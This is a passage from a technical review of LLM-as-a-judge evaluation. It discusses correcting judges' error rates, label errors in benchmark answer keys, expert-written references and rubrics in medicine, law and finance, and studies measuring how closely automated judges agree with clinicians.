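true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, along with a confidence interval that reflects the limited number of human labels.

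Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers as harmful and has a specificity of 0.98. If experts find that its sensitivity is 0.60, the corrected rate of harmful answers is 0.04 / 0.58, or 6.9%. If lay annotators put the sensitivity at 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.04 / 0.93, or 4.3%. For a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a month, the difference is about 2,600 harmful answers a month.

The same judge could get both sensitivity figures, depending on who labelled the validation set. For example, a set might contain 100 harmful answers, of which lay annotators recognise 60. The judge flags 57 of those 60, but only three of the 40 that the annotators missed. Its sensitivity is 57/60, or 0.95, against the lay labels and 60/100, or 0.60, against expert labels. If the set also contained 900 harmless answers, specificity would barely change, because the lay labels would add only three false alarms, which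 are the harmful answers that the judge flagged and the annotators missed.

In this example, correcting with lay labels is worse than not correcting at all, because the raw figure of 6% is closer to 6.9% than the corrected figure of 4.3% is. The formula works as intended, but it estimates roughly how many answers the lay annotators would have called harmful if they had read them all. Lee and colleagues explicitly state their assumption that human evaluation is the ground truth.

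In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that assumption even outside specialised fields. They argue that people overlook subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. On difficult comparisons, human verdicts were inconsistent for about a third of pairs when the two answers were swapped.

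The correction also requires enough labels. If the expert sensitivity of 0.60 came from 30 harmful answers, the corrected rate could plausibly lie between about 5.5% and 10%. Specificity matters even more when the fault is rare. If specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be 5.3%, and if it were 0.99, the rate would be 8.5%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine judge and expert labels and reduce this instability by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range.

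*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge monitoring AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. The judge caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flagged rate of zero, neither the formula nor any other correction could recover those defects.

Finally, the judge must make errors at the same rate on the new answers as on the validation set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a GPT-5.4 classifier on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. The risk is greater when a developer switches models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates for a new model assumes that the judge treats both models' answers alike. Suppose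 a new chatbot is just as harmful as the old one, but its errors are more plausible, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The judge would flag 4.6% of answers, and the old correction would turn this into an estimate of 4.5%. The developer would then report that the rate of harmful answers had fallen from 6.9% to 4.5%, although it had not changed.

### Wrong answers in benchmark keys

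A benchmark's answer key is also a set of labels, and its mistakes can affect every model tested on it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular image, text and audio datasets, and had five crowd workers check each label selected for review. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. For the image collection ImageNet, the estimate was about 6%, but it rose to nearly 20% when experts also reviewed images that the algorithm had not flagged.

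Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet as a whole, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. There, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes, like the judge that copies its annotators. They calculated that if mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 3%, ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

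Some specialised benchmarks have higher error rates than that. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note and scripts to compute the answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently recorded a haemoglobin value as albumin. In another, a correction for high blood sugar was applied to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

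To check their revised answers, Ye and colleagues had physicians work out 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing the original or revised answers. The physicians agreed with the original answer in 10 cases and with the revised one in 37. Grading recent models against the original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. That figure is less certain than the physicians' results because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the revised answers, and the graded models may share some of its mistakes. The researchers ran five copies of Gemini and in most cases required at least four to agree, but they acknowledge that voting cannot catch an error that all five copies make.

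For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, one emergency physician on the research team audited 241 reference answers and rated 44% fully correct and 29.5% wrong. Many errors came from software that misread clinical language, for example by taking "history of" a condition to mean that the patient no longer had it. Reference errors accounted for 63% of the automatic scorer's wrongful rejections. A developer who saw only the rejections might have tried to improve the scorer when the reference answers needed correcting.

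In law, *From Query to Counsel* (2026) found a substantial number of flawed answers to the consultation questions in LawBench, a Chinese benchmark whose answers come from websites where people seek legal advice. The flaws included wrong legal conclusions and misread statutes. A language model flagged possible errors and drafted corrections, which legal professionals then reviewed line by line.

Error rates in financial benchmarks vary widely. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) corrected between 6.6% and 12.8% of the answers in four test sets. On one of them, CodeFinQA, DeepSeek-V3 had led DeepSeek-R1 by 61.8% to 60.9%, but after the revision R1 led by 87.4% to 85.4%. Wrong answers cannot fully explain the change, because both scores rose by more than 23 points while the researchers corrected only 6.9% of the answers in that set. They also clarified questions and specified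 units and formats more strictly. By contrast, when two financial experts reviewed a tenth of the items in *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), they corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another. These corrections changed model scores on the reviewed items by at most 1.4 points.

A faulty key can also leave the ranking of models almost intact. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the key for 612 medical questions, most of which had divided the leading models or been answered wrongly by all twelve models tested. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, still rejected it for 125 questions. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points, but the only change in the ranking was that it separated two tied models. This was a model's opinion of the key, not a physician's, and models may share a mistaken reason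 for rejecting a correct answer. But the stable ranking is what one would expect if the key's errors lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 answers to FinQA questions that the key marked as wrong, and found that seven were marked wrong because of faults in the key or the question. If a key is wrong on 3% of questions, the errors hardly matter for a model that scores 60%, but they may account for most of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 96%. In *From Small to Large*, there were 94 questions that no model had solved but on which at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key's. The audit rejected the key on 59 of them.

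## How expert-written answers and rubrics guide a judge

Experts can guide a judge by writing reference answers or rubrics. A correct reference answer can make up for much that the judge does not know, but a faulty one misleads any judge that relies on it. Reference answers work best when a question has one correct result, such as an accounting entry, because the judge only has to compare the response with the reference. Rubrics suit questions that competent professionals would answer differently, such as how to handle a dispute with a builder.

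### Reference answers for questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured the value of reference answers. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions with reference answers for the BFF-Bench benchmark. Each pair took about an hour to write, edit and check. In one question, a business leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. A careless judge might accept an answer that treats the $3,000 as the cost for 2023. The analysts' answer spreads the full $21,000 evenly over the lease, which makes the cost for 2023 $7,875, and records the unpaid $4,875 as an accrued expense.

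Six models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a general benchmark, producing 1,200 responses. Three annotators labelled each response to create the VERDICTS dataset, marking a response incorrect if any part of it was wrong. Even so, all three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure".

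Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge had to pick the correct response from a pair in which one was correct and one incorrect, both answering the same question. It received no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written one. The table shows the agreement between three of the judges and the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, with separate results for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had not.

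| Judge and its own result on the question | No reference | Own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4, correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4, incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

When GPT-4o judged responses using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. Human-written references raised its kappa on the questions it could not answer to 0.83. When judges graded one response at a time, the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them.

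The design of the test accounts for part of this improvement. The annotators also had the human-written reference and were told to grade as if it were correct, so a judge given the same reference applied the same standard. If the reference was wrong, the annotators and the judge could all agree on a wrong verdict. Expert references do contain slips. One published answer divides $183.16 million by $550.75 million and gives 33.24% instead of 33.26%. That difference disappears in rounding, but a larger error would not have shown up in the kappas.

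Experts may not need to write every reference themselves. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges its human-verified answers as references. Kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. When people deliberately made the references wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, mainly because the judges rejected correct responses. A reference's correctness therefore matters more than who wrote it.

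Checking a model's reference answers is probably quicker for experts than writing their own, though the study did not time it. But GPT-4o answered only 68% of BFF-Bench correctly, so experts would still have had to write or repair about 50 of the 160 references. Skipping the check is risky, as MT-Bench shows. GPT-4 wrote the references that came with it, and for 15 of the 40 questions they were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. In one, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that a triangle with an area of 3 had an area of 0.

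The judges in this study are now old. Current models could probably answer many of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, so they would need fewer references for them. However, developers learn most from questions that are hard for the models they are testing, and a judge of similar ability will often need help with the same questions.

### How a rubric becomes a score

In the usual method, the judge takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it, yes or no. Desirable content earns points, and harmful content loses them. The score is

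score = total points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

Negative points do not count in the denominator, so an answer that contains everything desirable and nothing harmful scores 100%.

Suppose a homeowner in England asks in December 2026 what to do about defective work that a builder did in March 2021. For most contract claims, she has six years from the breach to start court proceedings. If she misses that deadline, the builder has a complete defence, however bad the work was. A lawyer and a lay annotator might assign points to the same criteria as follows:

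| Criterion | Lawyer's points | Lay annotator's points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the six-year limit and the March 2027 deadline | 10 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a formal letter to the builder before suing | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends photographs and an independent report | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Is well organised | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
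| Says that negotiating stops the clock | −8 | −2 | No | No |

With the lawyer's points, answer A scores 14/20 (70%) and answer B scores 10/20 (50%). A loses two points for poor style, and B loses ten for omitting the limitation period. With the lay annotator's points, A scores 6/20 (30%) and B scores 17/20 (85%). The judge's yes-or-no verdicts are the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only those would find nothing wrong. This is why someone qualified also has to set the points.

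If B had falsely added that negotiating with the builder stops the clock, the lawyer's rubric would have reduced its score to 10%. A well-organised answer that made this claim and met no other criterion would score −7/20, or −35%. Evaluators often clip negative scores to zero. Doing so before averaging hides the difference between a useless answer and a dangerous one. For example, scores of 80% and −40% average 20%, but the average rises to 40% if the evaluator clips each score first.

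Adding points also lets several minor strengths make up for a fatal omission. Giving the omission a very large weight reduces this problem, and a worst-rating rule like Narayanan and Singh's avoids it.

### Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical benchmark of this kind. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues, or about ten per dialogue. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. Most are specific to one dialogue, so they can require the warning or question that the patient's situation calls for.

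Specific rubrics seem to help judges. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had several Qwen models compare physicians' replies to HealthBench questions with bad replies that another model had written to satisfy the rubrics of unrelated questions. The judges identified the physicians' replies more accurately with question-specific rubrics than with general ones or none. With general rubrics, they often marked both replies as satisfactory, which produced a tie. However, the bad replies were poorly suited to the questions, so the experiment does not show that specific rubrics help a judge tell a good reply from a slightly flawed one.

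HealthBench also includes physicians' own verdicts on whether replies meet the criteria, which researchers can use to test a judge. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B this way, using it in place of OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1. They report macro-F1, which measures how accurately a judge identifies met and unmet criteria, with a maximum of 1. It gives both groups equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. The judge therefore matched physicians about as well as they matched each other, but neither score is high. Physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a written criterion.

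Using a different judge changed HealthBench scores by up to 11.6 points, so a developer can compare two medical models only if the same judge graded both.

### Professionals' rubrics in ProfBench

PRBench provides expert-written criteria for law and finance, and *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. Thirty-eight professionals created its 80 tasks, spending 10 to 20 hours on each. For each task, they wrote 15 to 60 criteria, explained why each one mattered, weighted it from 1 to 4, and then graded three models' responses. One finance task is to write an investment memo about IFFIm, an organisation that raises money for vaccines on capital markets. One criterion is that the memo must state that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could damage its credit rating, which few lay annotators would think to require.

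Experts needed more than professional knowledge to write usable criteria. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. A common requirement was that each criterion make sense on its own, because the judge receives only the response and one criterion, not the original task. A criterion such as "applies the rate from the previous step correctly" does not specify which rate the expert meant.

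Experts applied the finished criteria very consistently. Two further experts in the same field regraded 1,127 pairs of response and criterion, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.912. Since the responses met about half of the criteria, that corresponds to agreement on roughly 96% of verdicts. Agreement may have been higher than in HealthBench because whether a report contains a particular figure leaves less room for opinion than whether a reply to a patient communicates well.

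Experts could apply the criteria almost unanimously, but the judges were less accurate. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 0.792, so about one verdict in five differed from the expert's. In finance, none of the more than 40 judges exceeded 0.734. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Many of these errors cancel out in an overall score. Wang and colleagues chose a cheaper judge, GPT-OSS-120B, whose overall scores for the three models differed from the experts' by 0.7 to 1.3 points and ranked the models in the same order. But the experts put OpenAI's o3 only 0.9 points ahead of Grok 4, while the judge put it 3.0 points ahead. An overall score can therefore be accurate enough to separate clearly different models but not close ones, and it is little help in deciding whether any single response is safe to use.

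Some of the judge's errors came from reading the response too narrowly. For example, one criterion required a reaction to take place in diethyl ether. The response named diethyl ether as the main solvent for every step and described the reaction later, but the judge did not connect the two. In another case, the judge was probably right. One criterion described a ylide, a reactive phosphorus compound, as forming by substitution. The judge objected that substitution produces a salt, which a base then converts into the ylide. This is the standard textbook account, but Wang and colleagues list the objection as a failure of the judge. Disagreements like this one are worth sending back to the expert who wrote the criterion.

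### Rubrics written by models

Expert-written criteria are expensive, so developers often have a model write them. This can make the evaluation circular. *Xpertbench* (2026) warns that a judge using AI-written criteria may reward a style similar to its own training material instead of professional merit. The paper's expert rubrics contain 15 to 40 weighted items per task.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model may have benefited from writing the criteria used to judge it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers for a benchmark called DeepResearch Bench, and its own reports scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of four dimensions, by far the best result. On ProfBench, where human professionals wrote the criteria, it scored 60.3%, behind o3 at 61.4% and GPT-5 at 65.9%. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so the comparison does not prove that the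 criteria favoured Gemini. A developer could test for this by having a different model or an expert rewrite the criteria.

Dhole and Agichtein compared model-written and physician-written rubrics. They instructed Qwen3-14B, a small model, to write criteria for HealthBench questions as a physician would, then matched each criterion with the most similar one by a physician. Without examples, the model's rubrics shared few words with the physicians', were only moderately similar in meaning, and missed much of the clinical detail. When the researchers first gave the model physicians' rubrics for 20 related questions, its rubrics became more similar to the physicians', and judges using them more often preferred good replies to bad ones.

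Expert criteria can therefore be useful beyond the questions for which experts wrote them. But these results do not show how good model-written rubrics can be. A larger model might need fewer examples, or none. Similarity to a physician's rubric is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the model may write a good criterion that the physician overlooked. In a better test, physicians would assess both kinds of rubric without knowing who wrote them, and record which important points each rubric left out.

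### Errors that no criterion mentions

Suppose a third answer to the homeowner meets every positive criterion in the lawyer's rubric and makes no false claim about negotiation, but tells her to hire a solicitor for her £5,000 claim because the builder will have to pay the fees if she wins. In England a claim of that size normally goes to the small claims track, where the winner can rarely recover a solicitor's fees, so she could win and still spend most of the money on her solicitor. No criterion covers fees, so a judge that agreed with a lawyer on every item would still give the answer full marks.

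Long answers make this more likely because they have more chances to meet criteria and more room for errors that the rubric does not cover. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained an open model, Apertus-70B, on medical material, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. After they adjusted for reply length, the scores were 35.7% and 40.3%, so the gain fell from 9.9 points to 4.6. Some of the extra length may have been useful to patients, since completeness improved more than any other measure across the six models they trained. But communication scores fell for four of those models.

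Adding a general criterion, such as "contains no serious legal error", to cover errors that experts failed to foresee leaves the judge to find those errors without help, as GPT-4o had to without a reference. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used two recent judges to check their medical training data, the judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These samples are tiny, but the results give no reason to trust a general criterion to catch unforeseen errors.

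It is safer to have experts read some high-scoring answers without the rubric and note anything they would not want a client or patient to see. If the same mistake keeps appearing, they can add a negative criterion for it. The number of criteria has to be limited, because judges have sometimes agreed less with clinicians when the judges' prompts contained many rules. Reading without the rubric also helps experts check the rubric as a whole, which is useful because the attorneys' rubric scores tracked quality poorly in JudgmentBench.

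### When rubrics go out of date

A criterion that is correct when an expert writes it can be wrong a year later. In March 2023, Florida cut the time limit for most negligence claims from four years to two. A rubric from 2022 that gives ten points for "four years" now rewards the wrong answer for a recent accident. The expert cannot just change this to "two years", because the old limit still applies to earlier accidents. The question has to give the date of the accident, and the criterion has to depend on it.

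Medical guidelines change. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended starting age for routine bowel cancer screening from 50 to 45. Some financial criteria expire on a schedule. For example, those that contain the US standard tax deduction go out of date every year. What counts as outdated can also depend on where the patient lives. The clinicians who advised Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues narrowed an instruction that said to avoid "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be the best one available in places with few resources.

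Developers cannot rely on a judge to notice an outdated criterion or reference. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, wrong references greatly reduced the judges' accuracy, although GPT-4o occasionally overruled one despite instructions that the reference was always correct. Developers can make updates easier by recording the statute, guideline or accounting standard behind each criterion, its date and where it applies. When a source changes, an expert can find the affected criteria and revise them before the new rule takes effect. If nobody does, a model that has learned the new rule will score lower than one that has not, and the developer may reject the better model.

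## How closely automated judges match clinicians

Researchers have compared LLM judges with experts more often in medicine than in law or finance, and the results conflict. Some judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, while others differ from an expert panel on more than half of its ratings. Much of the difference comes from what the judge has to decide and how the researchers measured agreement.

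### Studies in which judges matched clinicians

Croxford and colleagues (2025) tested automated judges on summaries of patients' records. They used the PDSQI-9, an instrument that rates nine qualities of a summary, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. In *Artificial Authority*, a review of medical judges, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) report that a judge running on OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians. This statistic, which has a maximum of 1, estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the summaries rather than between the raters. The median difference between the judge's scores and the clinicians' was zero. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) report that adding the judge to the clinicians, or substituting it for one, did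 not significantly change the instrument's reliability.

MedHELM, a benchmark that covers many medical tasks, uses a jury of several models. Its developers recruited 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians. The jury therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was so low that neither the jury nor a second clinician predicted a particular clinician's judgment well.

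VeriFact has the narrower task of checking whether a patient's record supports each statement in an account of a hospital stay. Its developers split two accounts of each of 100 patients' stays, one written by a clinician and one by a model, into a total of 13,290 statements. Three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling them. Genovese and colleagues report that VeriFact's best configuration agreed with the clinicians' final labels on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single-fact claims. The clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of the single-fact claims from model-written accounts, but on only 66.6% of the sentences from human-written ones. VeriFact often marked clinicians' sentences as unsupported because they included details missing from the record.

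Collaco and colleagues tested their own judge on 1,285 exchanges that 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had with an assistant. The assistant answers questions about preparing for an operation and recovering from it. Two physicians independently classified each exchange by whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The judge followed the same steps, with tie-breaking rules, worked examples and approved clinical guidance in its prompt. Its classification matched the physicians' final one in 93.1% of cases (kappa 0.852).

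The judge flagged 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong, a sensitivity of 90%, and passed 878 of the 928 they considered good, a specificity of 95%. (The paper uses the two terms the other way round.) It put the assistant's overall accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%. The researchers examined the 50 good answers that the judge rejected and found that in half of them it had required a more complete or specific answer than the physicians did. They did not do the same analysis for the 35 bad answers that the judge passed, although those are more dangerous to patients. Both the judge and the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make the same mistakes.

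*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validates VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Language models played the users in 90 conversations with chatbots. Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations, three per conversation, on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it should have. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 between the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and a GPT-4o judge. For three other judges, agreement with the consensus was between 0.77 and 0.82.

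The judges were worse at recognising the most serious failures. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 ratings, and the four judges each caught between 82 and 90 of them, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%. GPT-4o seldom penalised a chatbot for diagnosing the user with a specific condition. It gave the harmful rating for this reason in one of 90 conversations, whereas the clinicians did so in 27 of their 270 ratings. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company whose staff developed the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

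### Comparing a judge with a consensus

The VERA-MH judge's 0.81 and the clinicians' 0.77 are not comparable, because the first measures the judge's agreement with a consensus and the second measures individual clinicians' agreement with each other. A consensus reduces the effect of individual quirks, so a competent rater will usually agree with it more than with another individual. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more individual rater, overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

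In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared nine automated judges with physicians. Five models answered questions from flashcards that German medical students use for revision, and ten physicians marked the answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in view. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was about as good as a typical physician on these short factual questions. It reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, while each physician compared with the consensus of the other nine averaged 0.709. Pairs of physicians averaged only 0.612, so comparing the judge's score with that figure would make it seem better than the physicians.

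The other eight judges scored between 0.33 and 0.62. Letting five models vote did not help, since the best combination scored 0.695. Five models both answered questions and judged answers. Four of them were 8 to 16 percentage points more lenient towards their own answers than judges from other model families were.

Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. As judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained. A developer who wants to send difficult cases to a physician therefore can't rely on such a judge to identify them by abstaining.

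The judge in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* had a similar kappa, 0.649, but the medical experts in that study reached 0.921 among themselves. The experts' figure probably overstates their agreement, because it comes from only 15 control questions per expert and the researchers had removed one of the six experts as an outlier. The comparison with the judge used 743 of the original 1,200 annotations, after the researchers excluded missing labels, control questions, faulty questions and the removed expert's labels.

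The judge was more lenient than the experts, accepting 270 of those 743 answers while they accepted 220. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that it passed about 83 of the 523 answers the experts rejected, so its sensitivity to rejected answers was roughly 84%. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements and identified several recurring causes, including unnecessary material that contained an error and medical terms that do not exist, such as hybrids of Polish and English or Latin.

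### Replacing an expert panel at a German hospital

Agreement statistics do not directly show how many decisions would change if a judge replaced the experts. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) calculated this for four sets of documents from a German university hospital. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. Each model judged with several kinds of instructions, and the researchers also tried a vote among three models. They then took a judge that aligned well with the experts in each format and substituted it for the panel:

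| Material | Experts | Format | Effect of the substitution (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical reports and of nursing records | At least three per summary | Scoring, mostly from 1 to 5 | Different rating in 57.2% of decisions (48.5–64.8%) |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one model-written | Four clinicians | Pairwise | Different winner in 41.7% of decisions (26.9–58.4%) |
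| 710 sections of letters explaining cancer recommendations to patients | Two oncologists | Pass-or-fail | 10% of major or critical errors missed (5–18%) |

The 57.2% may be less serious than it sounds, because many of the changes could be of a single point, and an individual clinician would also sometimes differ from the panel. Average errors give a fairer comparison. On the medical reports, every judge's average distance from the panel's median score was significantly greater than the human benchmark of 0.53 points. On the nursing records, where the benchmark was 0.82 points, most judges were statistically indistinguishable from the clinicians.

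The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. On the medical reports, the substituted judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rated accuracy 0.66 points too high on average and conciseness 1.31 points too high. It rated thoroughness too low, by 0.48 points on the medical reports and 1.05 on the nursing records. A developer who revised a summariser to raise this judge's scores would tend to make the summaries longer, although clinicians already rated them less concise than the judge did. The developer would also get too little warning about factual errors.

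In the pairwise test, clinicians favoured the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of decisions and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The automated judge favoured the model-written summary in 33.7% and never declared a tie. These percentages do not measure quality alone, since one of the five criteria was which summary a human had written. Order also affected the judges' choices, and all of the judges matched the clinicians less often when the human-written summary came second. The accuracy of MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, fell from 54% to 30%.

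One of the judges, a Qwen3 model, had written the model summaries, so it might have recognised them. But other judges switched towards these summaries more often than Qwen3 did. Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judges shared a preference for the surface style of model-written text.

The 10% miss rate, the lowest for any combination of model and instructions, came from the same Qwen3 model when its prompt included detailed rules. A version of that model that reasons before answering caught only 62% of the errors with the same rules, and MedGemma caught 13%. The best detector also raised many false alarms, so overall it agreed with the oncologists less than any other judge tested. It could help choose which letters a clinician should read first, but a hospital could not safely let it approve letters on its own.

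Pakull and colleagues also report that judges diverged most from clinicians where the clinicians were unanimous. This was true only of the scoring format, partly because of how divergence was measured, which was by comparing the distribution of the judge's scores with the distribution of the clinicians'. If three clinicians give a summary 3, 4 and 5, a judge's 3 falls within their range, but if all three give it 4, the same 3 does not overlap with their scores. However, the judges' scores were on average slightly closer to the clinicians' median score on items where the clinicians agreed more. In the pairwise test, the judges also did better where there was a clear majority than where the clinicians were divided.

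More detailed instructions did not reliably improve the judges. Adding the hospital's training rules for human raters made every model's scores less accurate, although it helped four of the six models detect more errors. Adding example judgments improved every model's pairwise accuracy but reduced one model's error detection by 15 percentage points. No set of instructions improved any model in all three formats, so a judge validated in one format may not work in another.

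The study's material came from only one hospital. It included just 35 pairs of discharge summaries, so the true share of changed winners could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to more than half. Each set of documents appeared in only one format, so the researchers could not separate the effects of format and material. All six models date from 2025, and newer or proprietary ones may do better. But the current proprietary judges in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* also disagreed with specialists about how to rank most of the systems.

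### Which criteria judges assess well

Automated judges tend to do best when a criterion is explicit and the evidence for it is in the text. An experiment by Diekmann and colleagues, described by Genovese and colleagues, allows criteria to be compared on the same answers. Four models each answered 270 patient questions, three experts labelled every answer, and five open models then judged the answers. The table shows the average rate at which the five judges matched the experts' median label.

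| Criterion | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 99% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |
| Empathy | 49% |

Some of the figures are high because the answers varied little, with few contradicting the scientific consensus. The researchers also wrote 35 plausible answers that did contradict it, and the judges flagged almost all of them. The average for missing content is low partly because one judge scored only 13%, while the other four averaged about 82%. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites 89% agreement on missing content, which seems to come from this experiment. If so, that figure is for one of the better judges.

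The task probably explains much of the difference. A judge can find a wrong drug name by reading the answer, but it may miss an omission for the same reason a lay annotator would. To assess harm, it has to predict what a patient might do after reading the answer and what would happen next. Clinicians also disagree about some of these judgments, as they did in HealthBench.

Williams and colleagues (2026) compared several automated judges with clinicians on answers to real questions from community health workers. The best judge was equivalent to the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, according to Collaco and colleagues, and the results varied with the model and the language. In the German hospital's pairwise test, substituting the judge changed the winner in 54.3% of decisions about clinical usefulness, but in 22.9% of decisions about which summary a human had written.

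Some results don't fit this pattern. On the German medical reports, gpt-oss-120b rated clinical usefulness about as accurately as clinicians did, while every judge did badly on conciseness, which may sound easy to observe. Judging whether a summary is concise requires knowing what its reader does not need, and a specialist knows that better than the judge does. GPT-4o also seldom gave the harmful rating for diagnosing the user, even though VERA-MH's rubric explicitly penalises it.

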